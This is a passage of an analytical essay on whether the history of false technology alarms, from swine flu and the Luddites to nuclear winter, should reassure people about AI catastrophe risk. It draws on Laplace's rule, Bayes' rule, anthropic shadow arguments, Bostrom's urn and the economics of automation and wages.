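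A count of warnings alone excludes the unsettled cases and those where critics overlooked a risk or precaution would have created one. Of the remaining 32 alarms on which regulators acted, 4 were false (12.5%). If all eleven unregulated alarms were also false, the total rises to 15 of 43 (35%). That assumption favours the sceptics, because one of the eleven is the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women. If every unsettled case also turns out to be harmless, the total rises to 47 of 75 (63%).

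Some of the 28 "real" risks are doubtful as well. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) published the original count in *Risk Analysis*, in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. Cox (2007) replied in the same journal that year. In *Regulatory False Positives*, he objects that they called a risk real when researchers had found only a statistical association, or when regulators had deliberately assumed the worst. Their list of real risks includes monosodium glutamate, a flavouring that American regulators consider generally safe. Cox has a fair point, so the true number of false positives could well be higher than four.

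Even a perfect classification of these 88 cases would not show how often alarms are false, because the collection includes only cases that someone had already called false. Some of the lists it drew on were compiled with little care. Critics of regulation had counted ozone depletion, global warming and lung cancer from second-hand smoke as false alarms. None of the 88 cases was a warning of human extinction.

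Officials based the swine flu campaign partly on an outside view. As far as they knew, every new strain of flu had caused a major epidemic, and this one resembled the virus that had killed 40–50 million people in 1918–19. About 40 million Americans received the vaccine, but the epidemic never came. By mid-December 1976 the authorities had received reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, including six deaths, and the illness was more common among vaccinated people. Hansen and Tickner still think it far from obvious that the decision to vaccinate was wrong, given what scientists knew and how many people might have died.

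False alarms can do serious harm. Demsas (2026) recalls in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything* that Ehrlich wanted to press the Indian government to sterilise men he thought had enough children, and wanted the United States to supply helicopters and surgical instruments. The potential for harm is a reason to demand good evidence before acting on a warning, but it has no bearing on whether a particular warning is true.

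### What the collections leave out

Many people know this history from collections of failed predictions. Pessimists Archive, an online project, gathers old newspaper scares about inventions such as the bicycle and the radio. The Center for Data Innovation's *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution* (2023) takes its examples from music, where the fears were about livelihoods and taste rather than mass death. People feared that albums would make concerts redundant, that radio would destroy the record industry, and that digital sampling would undermine musicianship.

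Such collections also cannot show what share of alarms were false, however large they grow, because they leave out the alarms that came true. Suppose an archive holds 400 false alarms. If another 100 alarms from the same years came true, then 80% of all alarms were false. If 1,600 came true, only 20% were.

Collections of failed warnings also tend to include harms that were averted, because a warning can look more foolish afterwards if people responded to it well. PreventionWeb notes that five of the histories in the European Environment Agency's report show the benefits of reacting quickly. Most of the report covers warnings that people ignored, so it is as selective as Pessimists Archive, but in the opposite direction.

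Some dangers have caused too little alarm. Cigarettes killed millions of people before most smokers became alarmed, so a list of past panics would not include smoking. Such cases do not change the share of alarms that were false, but they matter because sceptics often draw a broader lesson, that people tend to exaggerate the dangers of new things. People made the opposite mistake with tobacco and lead, and the death tolls were very large.

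Critics of the argument from past panics say that examples like coffee, which people once feared, should hardly change anyone's mind about AI, because everybody already knows that some fears are mistaken. The example would be informative only if it had been drawn at random from all past fears, and people who cite it have usually looked for a fear that seems silly. The fear of coffee was also less silly than it looks, since rulers worried that coffee houses would breed sedition, and political opponents did meet in them.

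The objection is sound, and it also applies to people who worry about AI. They often recall that in 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of useful energy from atoms as "moonshine", and that Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction almost immediately afterwards. The story shows that an eminent scientist can be wrong about what is impossible, but not how often that happens. Anecdotes from either side give people who are completely certain a reason to doubt, but they are of little other use.

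Estimating how often alarms about technology have been false requires a list that includes alarms whatever their outcome. In *marcel2's quick takes*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2023, the user marcel2 asked why nobody had paid a researcher to build one, having asked several people working on AI safety and found no such dataset. The user wanted it to record, among other things, whether several people working on the technology had thought it could be very bad for society. Hansen and Tickner's count can't replace such a list because it starts from accusations of false alarm and covers only health and the environment.

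### A recurring pattern since the First World War

In his Palladium essay on the life cycle of an apocalypse, Ben Landau-Taylor makes a better historical case than the collectors do. He tries to explain why predictions of doom keep appearing whether or not they are true.

Landau-Taylor dates the first popular fear of this kind to the years after 1918, when people across the West began to worry that ever more powerful weapons would end civilisation. The fear helped to inspire the League of Nations and limits on warships. In 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former prime minister, told the British parliament that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, mainly through attacks from the air. Bombers did burn London, Dresden and Tokyo in the war that followed, but European civilisation survived. Landau-Taylor estimates that the war killed about 7% of Europe's people, roughly the same share as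 the Thirty Years' War three centuries earlier, and the worst-hit Japanese cities had regained their populations within about a decade.

In Landau-Taylor's account, later fears have followed a common course. Scholars describe something that would destroy civilisation if it went far enough, and their reasoning is usually sound. Some of them then present a vivid scenario, based on weaker assumptions, in which it happens within a decade or two. Activists, journalists and novelists repeat the scenario without the caveats. After twenty or thirty years the public gradually loses interest, although nobody has refuted the original reasoning, and fear of a new mechanism replaces the old one. Fear of worldwide radiation gave way to fear of nuclear winter, and fear of toxic pollution gave way to fear of a planet too hot to live on.

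He finds the same jump from "possible" to "soon" in forecasts about AI. His examples include Ajeya Cotra's long 2020 analysis of when transformative AI might arrive. Cotra assumed a path that she acknowledged was relatively unrealistic, because it was easier to analyse. Without such simplifications, he argues, the forecasts amount to a group of well-informed people feeling that transformative AI will arrive soon.

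If Landau-Taylor is right, the amount of public alarm about AI is poor evidence of danger, since such stories have a large audience in any case. This helps the sceptics, but it does not show that catastrophe is unlikely, because a true warning could spread in the same way. He accepts that technology's destructive power has grown over time, and his advice to judge each prediction separately amounts to taking the inside view. His timetable does not settle the question for AI either, because he dates the popular fear to the release of ChatGPT in 2022, and by his reckoning the public will not lose patience for many years.

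The pattern is also less regular than he suggests, because he passes over some of the averted harms. He says the normal operation of industry solved pollution. Yet he also says that most wealthy countries mandated the filters and other improvements during the 1970s, and industry gave up ozone-depleting chemicals under an international treaty. People took those measures because others had raised the alarm. He also discusses nuclear winter, and reports that smoke from Canadian wildfires in 2017 cleared from the stratosphere faster than the models predicted. Scientists who defend the nuclear winter hypothesis reply that the smoke rose into the stratosphere after the sun heated it, as their theory requires.

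### When the builders give the warning

AI stands out on the variable that marcel2 wanted to record. Unlike anyone who warned about the bicycle, the heads of leading AI companies say that their own product might kill everyone.

People have also warned about technologies they were developing besides AI. In the table of ten alarms, they did so for nuclear weapons, recombinant DNA, grey goo and the year 2000 bug. One of these was at least partly an averted harm, two remain open, and recombinant DNA was probably a false alarm. Outsiders raised the other six. Five of those have a clear result, and three of the five were false (coal, overpopulation and the collider). Developers have a slightly better record than outsiders, but there are far too few cases for this to be strong evidence.

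There are better reasons to take insiders seriously. They know the technology, and they usually have a financial motive to play down its dangers, as the companies that sold leaded petrol and ozone-depleting chemicals did. A manufacturer who admits to a danger is therefore more believable than one who denies it.

Experts can also raise false alarms. In 1950 Szilard, who had helped start the American atomic bomb project, popularised the idea that bombs laced with cobalt could make the whole Earth radioactive. Nobody ever built such a bomb, and Landau-Taylor considers this outcome practically impossible because weather spreads fallout too unevenly. When President Ford consulted leading scientists about swine flu, they voted unanimously for mass vaccination.

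Drexler, who warned about grey goo, was also the chief enthusiast for molecular machines and expected them to be immensely powerful. Someone who overestimates a technology's power will tend to exaggerate both its benefits and its dangers. The same could be true of people who run AI companies, who also have a commercial motive to exaggerate.

A survey of AI researchers can reduce the second worry, since most of them do not run companies. In late 2023, Katja Grace and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave such an outcome at least a 10% chance. Most of the researchers invited did not reply, and those who did may be more or less worried than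 the rest.

Landau-Taylor dismisses this kind of survey, citing the forecasting researchers Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock for the view that pooled predictions are uninformative about an event such as the arrival of superintelligent AI. He may well be right that nobody should treat 5% as a measurement of the risk. The survey is better evidence on whether the alarm comes only from people who don't understand the technology. Alarm about the collider largely did, and the specialists could offer a reason for confidence that any other physicist could check. AI researchers have not agreed on a comparable reason.

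## What probability does a record without catastrophe support?

No technology has wiped out humanity, but this does not mean the next one has no chance of doing so. A family that has lived in a house for 24 years without a fire still buys insurance. Sceptics who cite the history of technology rarely say what probability of catastrophe they infer from it. Pierre-Simon Laplace developed a method for estimating such probabilities in the eighteenth century, when he asked how confident people should be that the sun will rise tomorrow.

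Laplace's rule of succession is for someone who has no idea how often an event happens and so treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After n cases without the event, that person should give it a 1/(n+2) chance of happening in the next case. One well-known list of general-purpose technologies has 24 entries. If all 24 were harmless, the rule gives a 1/26 chance, or 3.8%, that the next one causes a catastrophe. With 100 harmless cases, the chance is 1/102, or 1.0%.

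The formula follows from dropping points at random on a line from 0 to 1. The position of the first point, the marker, is the unknown rate. Each further point is a technology, and it counts as a catastrophe if it lands to the left of the marker. If 24 technologies were all harmless, the marker is the leftmost of 25 points, which has a probability of 1/25. For the next technology to be the first catastrophe, its point must be the leftmost of all 26 and the marker must be second, which has a probability of 1/26 × 1/25. Dividing this by 1/25 gives 1/26, the probability that the next technology is a catastrophe given that the first 24 were harmless.

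The record also fits rates well above 3.8%. If every technology had an 11.7% chance of causing a catastrophe, 24 in a row would turn out harmless 5% of the time. Statisticians therefore call 11.7% the 95% upper bound. For 100 harmless cases, the bound is 3.0%. A harmless record sets no lower bound, because it also fits a rate of zero.

Laplace's rule gives a 50% chance that the first technology will destroy humanity. After 24 harmless technologies, it still gives a 50% chance of at least one catastrophe among the next 25. Few people believe either figure. The result depends on the prior, which can be expressed simply as a number of imaginary cases added to the real ones.

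| Imaginary cases added | Estimate before the record | After 24 harmless cases | After 100 harmless cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 catastrophe, 1 harmless (Laplace's rule) | 50% | 3.8% | 1.0% |
| Half a catastrophe, half a harmless case | 50% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| 1 catastrophe, 99 harmless | 1% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| 1 catastrophe, 999 harmless | 0.1% | 0.098% | 0.091% |

A sceptic can reasonably reject 3.8% as too high, but the lower figure will come mostly from what the sceptic believed before counting the cases. Twenty-four harmless cases are strong evidence against a rate of 30%, which would produce such a record about once in 5,000 tries. But they hardly help distinguish a rate of 1% from one in a million, because the same record would occur 79% of the time at 1% and almost always at one in a million, making it only about 1.3 times as likely at the lower rate.

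Some sceptics argue that estimates should start from zero because humanity has never gone extinct. Under the rules of probability, no evidence can raise an estimate of exactly zero, so anyone who started at zero would have to stay there even during a catastrophe.

### When the next case differs from the earlier ones

This arithmetic assumes that the cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order makes no difference to the estimate. Suppose 24 lorries have crossed a bridge safely. If they all weighed about the same, their crossings are good evidence that another lorry of that weight will cross safely. But if each was heavier than the one before, the order matters, and the rule of succession does not apply to the next lorry, which is heavier still.

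People who fear AI think technology resembles the second bridge, because its destructive power has grown over time. A sceptic can answer that engineers have also been strengthening the bridge, because societies have become better at testing and regulating what they build. Both claims are about how the cases have changed, and counting the harmless ones can't show which claim is right.

Laplace used his rule to calculate odds of about 1.8 million to 1 that the sun would rise the next day, assuming that history went back 5,000 years. He added that anyone who understood what makes it rise should be far more confident. Knowledge of how something works can outweigh a count of past outcomes, and it can raise the estimated risk as well as lower it. For example, a driver who sees a crack in a bridge should not be reassured by the lorries that crossed safely before it appeared.

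### What a history of false warnings shows

A list of harmless technologies helps estimate how likely a catastrophe was before anyone gave a warning, while a list of failed warnings helps judge how far a new one should change that estimate. Palladium remarks that "the demand for techno-apocalypses is much greater than the supply", and a reader might conclude that such warnings are worthless.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows that a warning can raise the probability of danger even when most warnings are false. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 technologies would cause a catastrophe, so the prior probability of danger, p, is 1%. People warn about 9 of the 10 dangerous technologies, so h, the chance of a warning if the danger is real, is 0.9. They also warn about half of the 990 harmless ones, so f, the chance of a warning if there is no danger,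 is 0.5. Of the 504 warnings, 9 are true, so the probability of danger after a warning is 9/504, or about 1.8%. The general formula is ph/(ph + (1 − p)f).

Hearing a warning in this example nearly doubles the estimate, even though more than 98% of the warnings are false. If people warned about only a tenth of the harmless technologies, f would be 0.1 and the estimate after a warning would rise to 8.3%.

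A warning is evidence of safety only if h is lower than f, that is, if dangerous technologies are less likely to attract warnings than harmless ones. If h were 0.3 and f were 0.5, a warning would lower the estimate from 1% to 0.6%. This could happen if the worst dangers were the ones nobody thought of, as Cochrane's concern about unknown unknowns might suggest. But a sceptic with this view would have to fear technologies that nobody warns about more than those that attract warnings.

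Nobody knows the values of h and f. Estimating f would require knowing what share of harmless technologies attracted a warning of extinction, and collections of old scares don't provide that. If such warnings are much rarer than scares about morals or livelihoods, f is small and each warning is stronger evidence of danger. No technology has caused extinction, so h can only be assumed. The number of people giving a warning can also mislead, because a thousand people repeating one argument add little evidence beyond what the first person offered.

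Only one warning of extinction, the collider alarm, has had a proper test. With a single false alarm, Laplace's rule would give the next warning a one in three chance of being true. Hardly anyone would accept that figure, but a sceptic who wants a lower one needs evidence beyond the record of extinction warnings.

### Nobody can observe their own extinction

Anyone who checks whether humanity has survived so far will find that it has, however dangerous the world is. *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, an essay from the blog Cold Button Issues, uses this point to argue against sceptics that people who predict the end of the world might, for all anyone knows, be very good at it, since nobody would be left to record a correct prediction.

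Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) apply the same idea to asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and exploding stars in *Anthropic Shadow*. They argue that estimates based on observed frequencies are systematically too low for disasters that could destroy all observers, because nobody can observe a history that contains no survivors. They call these unobservable histories the anthropic shadow.

In their main example, a supervolcano has a 50% chance of erupting in each period, and life has a 10% chance of surviving an eruption. Out of 1,000 planets with these odds, 500 have an eruption in a given period, and life survives on 50 of them. Life also survives on the 500 planets without an eruption. Only 50 of the 550 planets with survivors, or one in eleven, had an eruption, so the true rate is 5.5 times the rate survivors observe.

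The argument casts doubt on one of the best reassurances from past technology panics, the collider physicists' point that cosmic rays had never destroyed the Earth. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, object that observers could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. They looked instead at when the Earth formed. If disasters that sterilise whole regions of space were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before disaster struck. The Earth formed about nine billion years after the Big Bang. From this late date, they inferred with 95% confidence that such disasters are at least 2.5 billion years apart on average.

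Thomas (2024) replies in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that no such correction is necessary. He agrees that survivors tend to see fewer eruptions than the true rate would suggest. But survival is also evidence that the rate is low, he argues, and the two effects cancel out.

This can be checked with the same volcano. Suppose that life has survived eleven periods and one eruption, and that the chance of an eruption in each period is either 1/2 or 1/11. Life would last that long 0.14% of the time at the higher rate and 39% of the time at the lower rate, so survival favours the lower rate by about 280 to 1. Among planets where life survives, exactly one eruption is about 3.9 times as likely at the higher rate. Combining the two gives about 72 to 1 in favour of the lower rate. A geologist who counted eruptions and ignored survival would get the same ratio.

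Readers of the Cold Button Issues essay argued over a similar example, in which a series of coin flips determines whether a tile stays blue or turns red. One showed that the tile's colour adds no information about the coin once the number of heads is known. Another replied that a person can see either colour but cannot observe being dead.

Thomas answers this by imagining a Martian, Jill, who faces no danger herself and would have seen it if life on Earth had died out. She can treat the Earth's long survival as evidence that fatal eruptions are rare. Thomas argues that Jack, who lives on Earth, can do the same, because he knows everything Jill knows about its history. The only difference is that he is Jack and she is Jill, which is not evidence about volcanoes.

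Ordinary survivorship bias differs because it comes from how people choose the sample. A researcher who seeks out ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet learns almost nothing about the diet from the fact that none has died of a heart attack. Another researcher could learn a great deal by picking ten young people on the same diet at random and finding that all of them reached 100. Thomas's analysis implies that humanity can learn from its survival much as the second researcher can.

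Thomas's reply is persuasive, though he acknowledges that it depends on contested assumptions about how people should reason when the number of observers is uncertain. *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* argues that the two main rival approaches to that problem both lead to his conclusion. If he is right, critics of the argument from past panics can't dismiss humanity's survival as uninformative, but they can still say that 24 cases are few and that AI is unlike them.

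They can also point to near misses, which survivors can observe. During the failed coup against Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991, the plotters at one point held all three of the Soviet Union's nuclear briefcases. In a count of catastrophes, 1991 looks the same as a year in which nothing went wrong.

### Bostrom's urn of inventions

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) gives another argument against taking comfort from the past, one that doesn't depend on the anthropic shadow. It compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls are moderately harmful or mixed ones, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. Bostrom considers the overall effect of the draws so far overwhelmingly positive, but says "We have just been lucky"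 not to have drawn a black ball.

Bostrom's main example is the atomic bomb. A bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make, but nobody knew that when Szilard thought of the chain reaction in 1933. He asks what would have happened if a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough. In that case, any capable science student could have destroyed a city, and no government could have prevented it by collecting all the glass in the world.

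The vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely unless states acquire much greater powers to police individuals and to cooperate with one another. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's people, a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade, or something equally bad. Humanity could recover from such devastation, so it need not be a catastrophe in the sense that matters for AI. He regards the hypothesis as an open question but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

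A long run of harmless draws shows that black balls are rare, but it is weak evidence that there are none. Suppose the urn holds 1,000 balls and is equally likely to contain one black ball or none. After 100 harmless draws, the chance that it contains a black ball falls only from 50% to 47%. The same 100 draws would practically rule out an urn in which a tenth of the balls were black.

The example also helps the sceptic, because the chance that the next ball is black is only about 1 in 1,900. Someone can take the vulnerable world hypothesis seriously and still think that any given invention is almost certainly harmless. To apply the hypothesis to AI, a critic has to explain why AI is more likely than other inventions to be a black ball.

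Bostrom says his urn metaphor has important limitations. Inventors do not draw balls at random. They tend to reach the easy ideas first, so later balls may be more powerful than earlier ones, and they can often examine a technology before they release it. The record also does not fully support his remark about luck, because if the urn contains no black balls, nobody needed luck to avoid them. The atomic bomb supports the remark better, since the bomb depends on physics that nobody chose.

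People also disagree about whose survival counts. Bostrom notes that the inventions that let Europeans cross oceans and conquer could count as a black ball for the indigenous populations of the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, who had not invented the ships and guns. A record that covers only humanity as a whole omits their destruction.

### Acting on a low probability

Even if the sceptics are right that the probability is low, it may still be worth reducing. A 0.1% chance of killing eight billion people means eight million deaths on average. A measure that removed a tenth of that risk would save 800,000 lives on average, before counting anyone not yet born. Airliner designers plan for much smaller probabilities, since regulators expect them to keep catastrophic system failures to around one in a billion flight hours.

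Sceptics answer that this reasoning would justify anything. Philosophers illustrate the problem with a story called Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger demands a man's wallet and promises to use magic to save a trillion lives in return. The promise is almost certainly a lie, but if the man gives it even one chance in a billion of being true, handing over the wallet saves a thousand lives on average. If he refuses, the stranger can promise to save more people. A person who always multiplied probabilities by stakes would have to give in to any stranger who promised enough.

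Drastic precautions can also carry small chances of vast harm. Bostrom writes that only constant surveillance of everyone on Earth could stop some black balls, and he accepts that building such a system could make oppression more likely. A permanent worldwide tyranny would be a catastrophe. Halting AI might also deprive people of a technology that could stop a deadly pandemic. Someone who counts the remote dangers of going ahead but not those of stopping will always decide to stop.

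The stakes may also be smaller than they look. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that common calculations exaggerate the value of preventing extinction, partly because they ignore the other dangers humanity faces. If those dangers gave humanity a 20% chance of dying out in every future century, it could expect to survive only about four more full centuries, even if AI never harmed anyone. Preventing an AI catastrophe would then secure far less than the millions of years that some calculations assume. An AI catastrophe would still threaten the eight billion people alive now, and the value of their lives does not depend on any assumption about the distant future.

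Pascal's mugging is a poor comparison for a risk of 1%, or even 0.1%, because people routinely insure their homes against dangers of that size. The objection is much stronger against someone who puts the risk at one in a trillion and relies on the size of the future to justify precautions. Between these extremes, the drawbacks of a precaution matter as much as the probability. *enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* includes a reader's quotation from Bostrom, who wrote that the strength of the case for surveillance and global governance is "roughly proportional" to the probability that his hypothesis is true. By that reasoning, a person who puts the risk from AI at 0.1% could support compulsory safety tests for new systems and still reject a worldwide ban.

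## Were the Luddites wrong, and does their case carry over to catastrophe?

Unlike almost all warnings of extinction, the warning that machines will ruin workers has been properly tested many times. Economists call the belief that machines cause lasting mass unemployment the Luddite fallacy, and two centuries of evidence contradict it. The Luddites themselves mostly had a narrower complaint, and some of them were right.

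### What the Luddites wanted

The Luddite movement began in 1811 among the stocking knitters of Nottinghamshire and continued on and off until 1816. Its members broke machines at night and signed threatening letters with the name of an invented leader, Ned Ludd. The knitters objected to employers who cut their pay and turned out shoddy stockings, not to knitting frames as such, which their trade had used for two centuries.

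The Luddites' aims differed by region, as Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth (2015) point out in *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth*. In Nottingham, wages and working practices mattered most. In Lancashire, machines were a convenient target in disputes with employers. Only the croppers of Yorkshire, who trimmed the surface of woollen cloth with heavy shears, clearly set out to slow mechanisation. Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death in 1812, and the government sent troops.

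Mokyr and colleagues conclude that later accounts have greatly exaggerated how far fear of machines caused the riots. If so, most Luddites did not commit the Luddite fallacy. A cropper could fear for his own trade without believing that machines would reduce total employment, and machines had largely replaced croppers by the 1830s.

### How work can survive machines

Cochrane described what economists call the compensation mechanism, in which machines lower prices and cheaper goods lead to new work. It can operate even if buyers want no more of the cheaper product, because they can spend what they save on something else. Firms also need people to build, repair and supervise the machines.

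Whether a machine raises employment in the trade that adopts it depends on how much more people buy at the lower price. Suppose 100 weavers each earn £1 a day and make 10 yards of cloth. If wages are the only cost, a yard sells for 10p. If a new loom doubles each weaver's output and wages stay the same, the price halves.

| | Before the loom | Sales triple | Sales rise by half |
|---|---|---|---|
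| Price per yard | 10p | 5p | 5p |
| Yards sold per day | 1,000 | 3,000 | 1,500 |
| Yards per weaver | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Weavers employed | 100 | 150 | 75 |
| Total spending on cloth | £100 | £150 | £75 |

Employment stays the same if sales double, because buyers then spend £100 on cloth as before. If sales triple, the trade hires 50 more weavers, and if they rise by only half, 25 lose their jobs.

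The 25 weavers need not stay unemployed. Their former customers now have £25 a day to spend on other things, which is enough to hire 25 people at the old wage. By the same arithmetic, the 50 extra weavers come from trades on which people now spend less. In both cases, the town has more cloth and as many jobs as before. But this holds only if the £25 goes to workers instead of the owners of other machines, and if the weavers can do the new work.

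Automation can increase employment in an industry at first and reduce it later. The economist James Bessen found this pattern in textiles, steel and cars, according to *You are not a horse*, a 2026 essay by the economist Brian Albrecht. Cloth became so cheap that people bought far more of it, and textile employment rose for decades. Eventually buyers had most of the cloth they wanted, and further automation reduced the number of jobs.

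Cotton spinning shows how a machine in one trade can create work in the next. According to Acemoglu and Johnson's *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024), spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of labour in the early 1700s. By about 1795, steam or water power and better machines had cut this to 300 hours. The cheap yarn increased demand for weavers, who still worked by hand, so their pay rose. In the best years, between 1780 and 1800, a weaver could reportedly earn 40 shillings for a four-day week. Many economists of the time concluded that machinery would be equally painless everywhere.

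There is also modern evidence of new kinds of work. *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) tracks new job titles through the indexes that US census clerks use to classify the jobs people write on their forms. Each index lists about 30,000 titles. Comparing successive editions shows when new ones appeared, such as fingernail technician in 2000 and solar photovoltaic electrician in 2018. The finding that most Americans work in occupations introduced after 1940 comes from this comparison, although many of the new titles are refinements of older work.

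Autor and colleagues also matched patents to occupations. New job titles and higher employment followed inventions that improved what an occupation produced. Inventions that took over workers' tasks reduced employment in those occupations and did not lead to new titles. Since 1980, the losses from the second kind seem to have grown while the gains from the first have not, though they caution that their measures are too rough for firm conclusions. So automation has not by itself produced new work.

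### Ricardo changes his mind

David Ricardo, one of the founders of modern economics, at first believed that machines benefited everyone. Suppose stocking makers could produce four times as much with the same labour, but people wanted only twice as many stockings. Ricardo assumed that employers would use the freed capital to hire the surplus workers to make something else. In 1819 he told the House of Commons that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour.

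Two years later he withdrew this view in a new chapter, "On Machinery", in the third edition of *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*. His example is an employer with £20,000, of which £7,000 is invested in buildings and equipment and £13,000 pays his workers. The employer has half of them spend a year building a machine worth £7,500. When it is finished, he takes his usual £2,000 profit and has £5,500 left for wages. His capital is still £20,000 and his profit has not fallen, but he can now employ fewer than half as many people.

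Ricardo concluded that the workers' belief that machines often harmed them "is not founded on prejudice and error". He still opposed discouraging the use of machinery, because he thought owners would take their capital abroad if it were discouraged. He also expected inventions to arrive gradually, and he thought higher profits would lead to more saving and eventually more hiring.

Mokyr and colleagues say Ricardo was terribly wrong about the overall demand for labour, and in the long run employment did grow. But he had claimed only that machines could harm workers as a class, and he was writing while weavers' pay was collapsing. Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers' distress probably changed his mind, since he entered Parliament in 1819 and sat on its committee on poor relief.

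### The long wait for higher wages

Some handloom weavers joined the Luddite riots in Lancashire. Acemoglu and Johnson report that in 1806 there were 184,000 handloom weavers, who earned about 240 old pence (£1) a week, twice the pay of cotton factory workers. By 1820 they earned 99 pence a week, and their real pay had more than halved. Over the same period, the number of handloom weavers rose to 240,000 and the factories added about 36,000 jobs, so anyone who counted only jobs would have thought that cotton workers were doing well.

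The power loom can explain only part of the fall in handloom weavers' pay. Factories employed only about 11,000 weavers in 1820, and the rates for handwoven cloth had been falling since about 1800. Weaving was easy to learn and cheap to start, so competition among the growing number of weavers probably lowered their pay as well. Few of them could change trades, because no other industry was growing fast enough to take them.

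Workers elsewhere in the economy also waited a long time for their wages to keep pace with output. According to Allen's *Engels' pause* (2009), output per British worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. Allen argues that wages lagged at first because the new technology raised the demand for capital, which increased the share of income going to profits. Owners reinvested those profits, and once they had built up enough capital, wages began to rise with output.

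Other economic historians dispute parts of this account. Gregory Clark believes wages grew considerably faster, though Allen finds his figures unconvincing. Nicholas Crafts (2022), in *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution*, agrees that workers' purchasing power lagged behind output, but finds that labour's share of national income changed little. In his figures, pay kept up with productivity when adjusted for the prices of the goods workers made, but not when adjusted for the prices of the goods they bought. If Crafts is right, the cost of living explains more of the delay and profits explain less.

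The delay may not have been unique. In *Technical change, globalisation and the labour market* (2021), Allen finds that average real wages in Britain and America have again been flat since the 1970s, even though output per worker has grown.

The economists' long-run claim still holds. Mokyr and colleagues find that the Industrial Revolution did not cause large-scale unemployment, and that the children of displaced weavers could become engineers or telegraph operators. They also accept that, by many estimates, wages took longer than an average working lifetime to catch up with productivity. A weaver who was 20 in 1800 would have been 60 in 1840, so his grandchildren's higher wages came too late to help him. He would have been right to fear that machines would make him poorer.

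### The horse argument

Ricardo also worried that horses would replace labourers. He argued that a farmer would dismiss fifty men if the food that supported them could feed horses that produced more. A century later, tractors replaced the horses. Albrecht reports that the United States had 4.3 million horses in 1840 and 27.3 million in 1920, but only about 3 million horses and mules on farms by 1960. The 1960 figure excludes animals kept elsewhere, so the comparison somewhat exaggerates the fall, but most working horses had gone.

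Wassily Leontief, a Nobel laureate who studied how industries supply one another, discussed how tractors had replaced horses in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable* (1979). In *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), he predicted that human workers would lose their importance in production as horses had. He thought history was no longer a reliable guide because computers were taking over mental work, whereas earlier machines had replaced muscle, an argument he made in 1982 that is reproduced in Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016).

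In the 2010s, Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, then both at MIT, revived the comparison between people and horses. They also noted differences, including that people, unlike horses, can vote and own property.

A long run of good outcomes can end, as it did for horses. The number of American horses rose more than sixfold during eighty years of steam engines and railways, partly because trains delivered more goods and passengers for horses to carry onwards. That growth ended once engines could do nearly everything that people had used horses for. A horse breeder in 1910 would have been wrong to take the earlier growth as proof that machines create work for horses.

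Albrecht accepts that if AI were a perfect substitute for human labour, employers would use only AI if it were even slightly cheaper. He doubts that it will be a perfect substitute. He argues that whenever AI makes something cheaper, customers spend the savings on something else. For human workers to be replaced as horses were, nothing that anyone buys could involve human work, not even delivering it or cleaning the building where it was made.

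He has some evidence that the savings go to human work. In 1929 Americans spent most of their money on physical goods, but as goods became cheaper they turned to services, which now make up about two-thirds of consumer spending. Service businesses also pay workers a larger share of their income than goods producers do. Workers receive 67% of the value added in the industries that buy the most software, compared with 55% in those that buy the least. In one set of experiments, people would pay 44% more for a human-made artwork if others could not have it, but only 21% more for one made by AI.

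Philip Trammell, whose argument Albrecht considers the best on the other side, expects such preferences to lose their effect because AI will keep adding new products that compete for people's money. New soft drinks similarly reduced original Coca-Cola's market share from half to less than a fifth, even though many customers stayed loyal. Albrecht answers that if 85% of spending went to products made without human labour, and labour made up 30% of the value of the rest, workers would still receive 4.5% of all spending (15% × 30%).

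Those percentages are assumptions, and 4.5% is a very small share for workers. If they receive 60% of income today, the economy would have to grow more than thirteenfold just to keep their total pay where it is. Horses also pass Albrecht's test, because Americans still keep millions of them for riding and racing, so demand for them never fell to zero. Showing that demand for people will not reach zero therefore does not rule out a collapse like the one in demand for horses.

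### Why comparative advantage does not guarantee a living wage

Mokyr and colleagues expect most workers to keep useful tasks because of comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. They call it nonsensical to suppose that machines could have a comparative advantage in all activities, and by definition they are right.

Suppose that in an hour a machine can draft 100 contracts or clean 10 rooms, while a person can draft one contract or clean one room. In the time it takes to clean a room, the machine could draft 10 contracts, but the person could draft only one. Both the person and the machine's owner therefore gain if the person cleans, the machine drafts, and they trade each cleaned room for more than one but fewer than 10 contracts.

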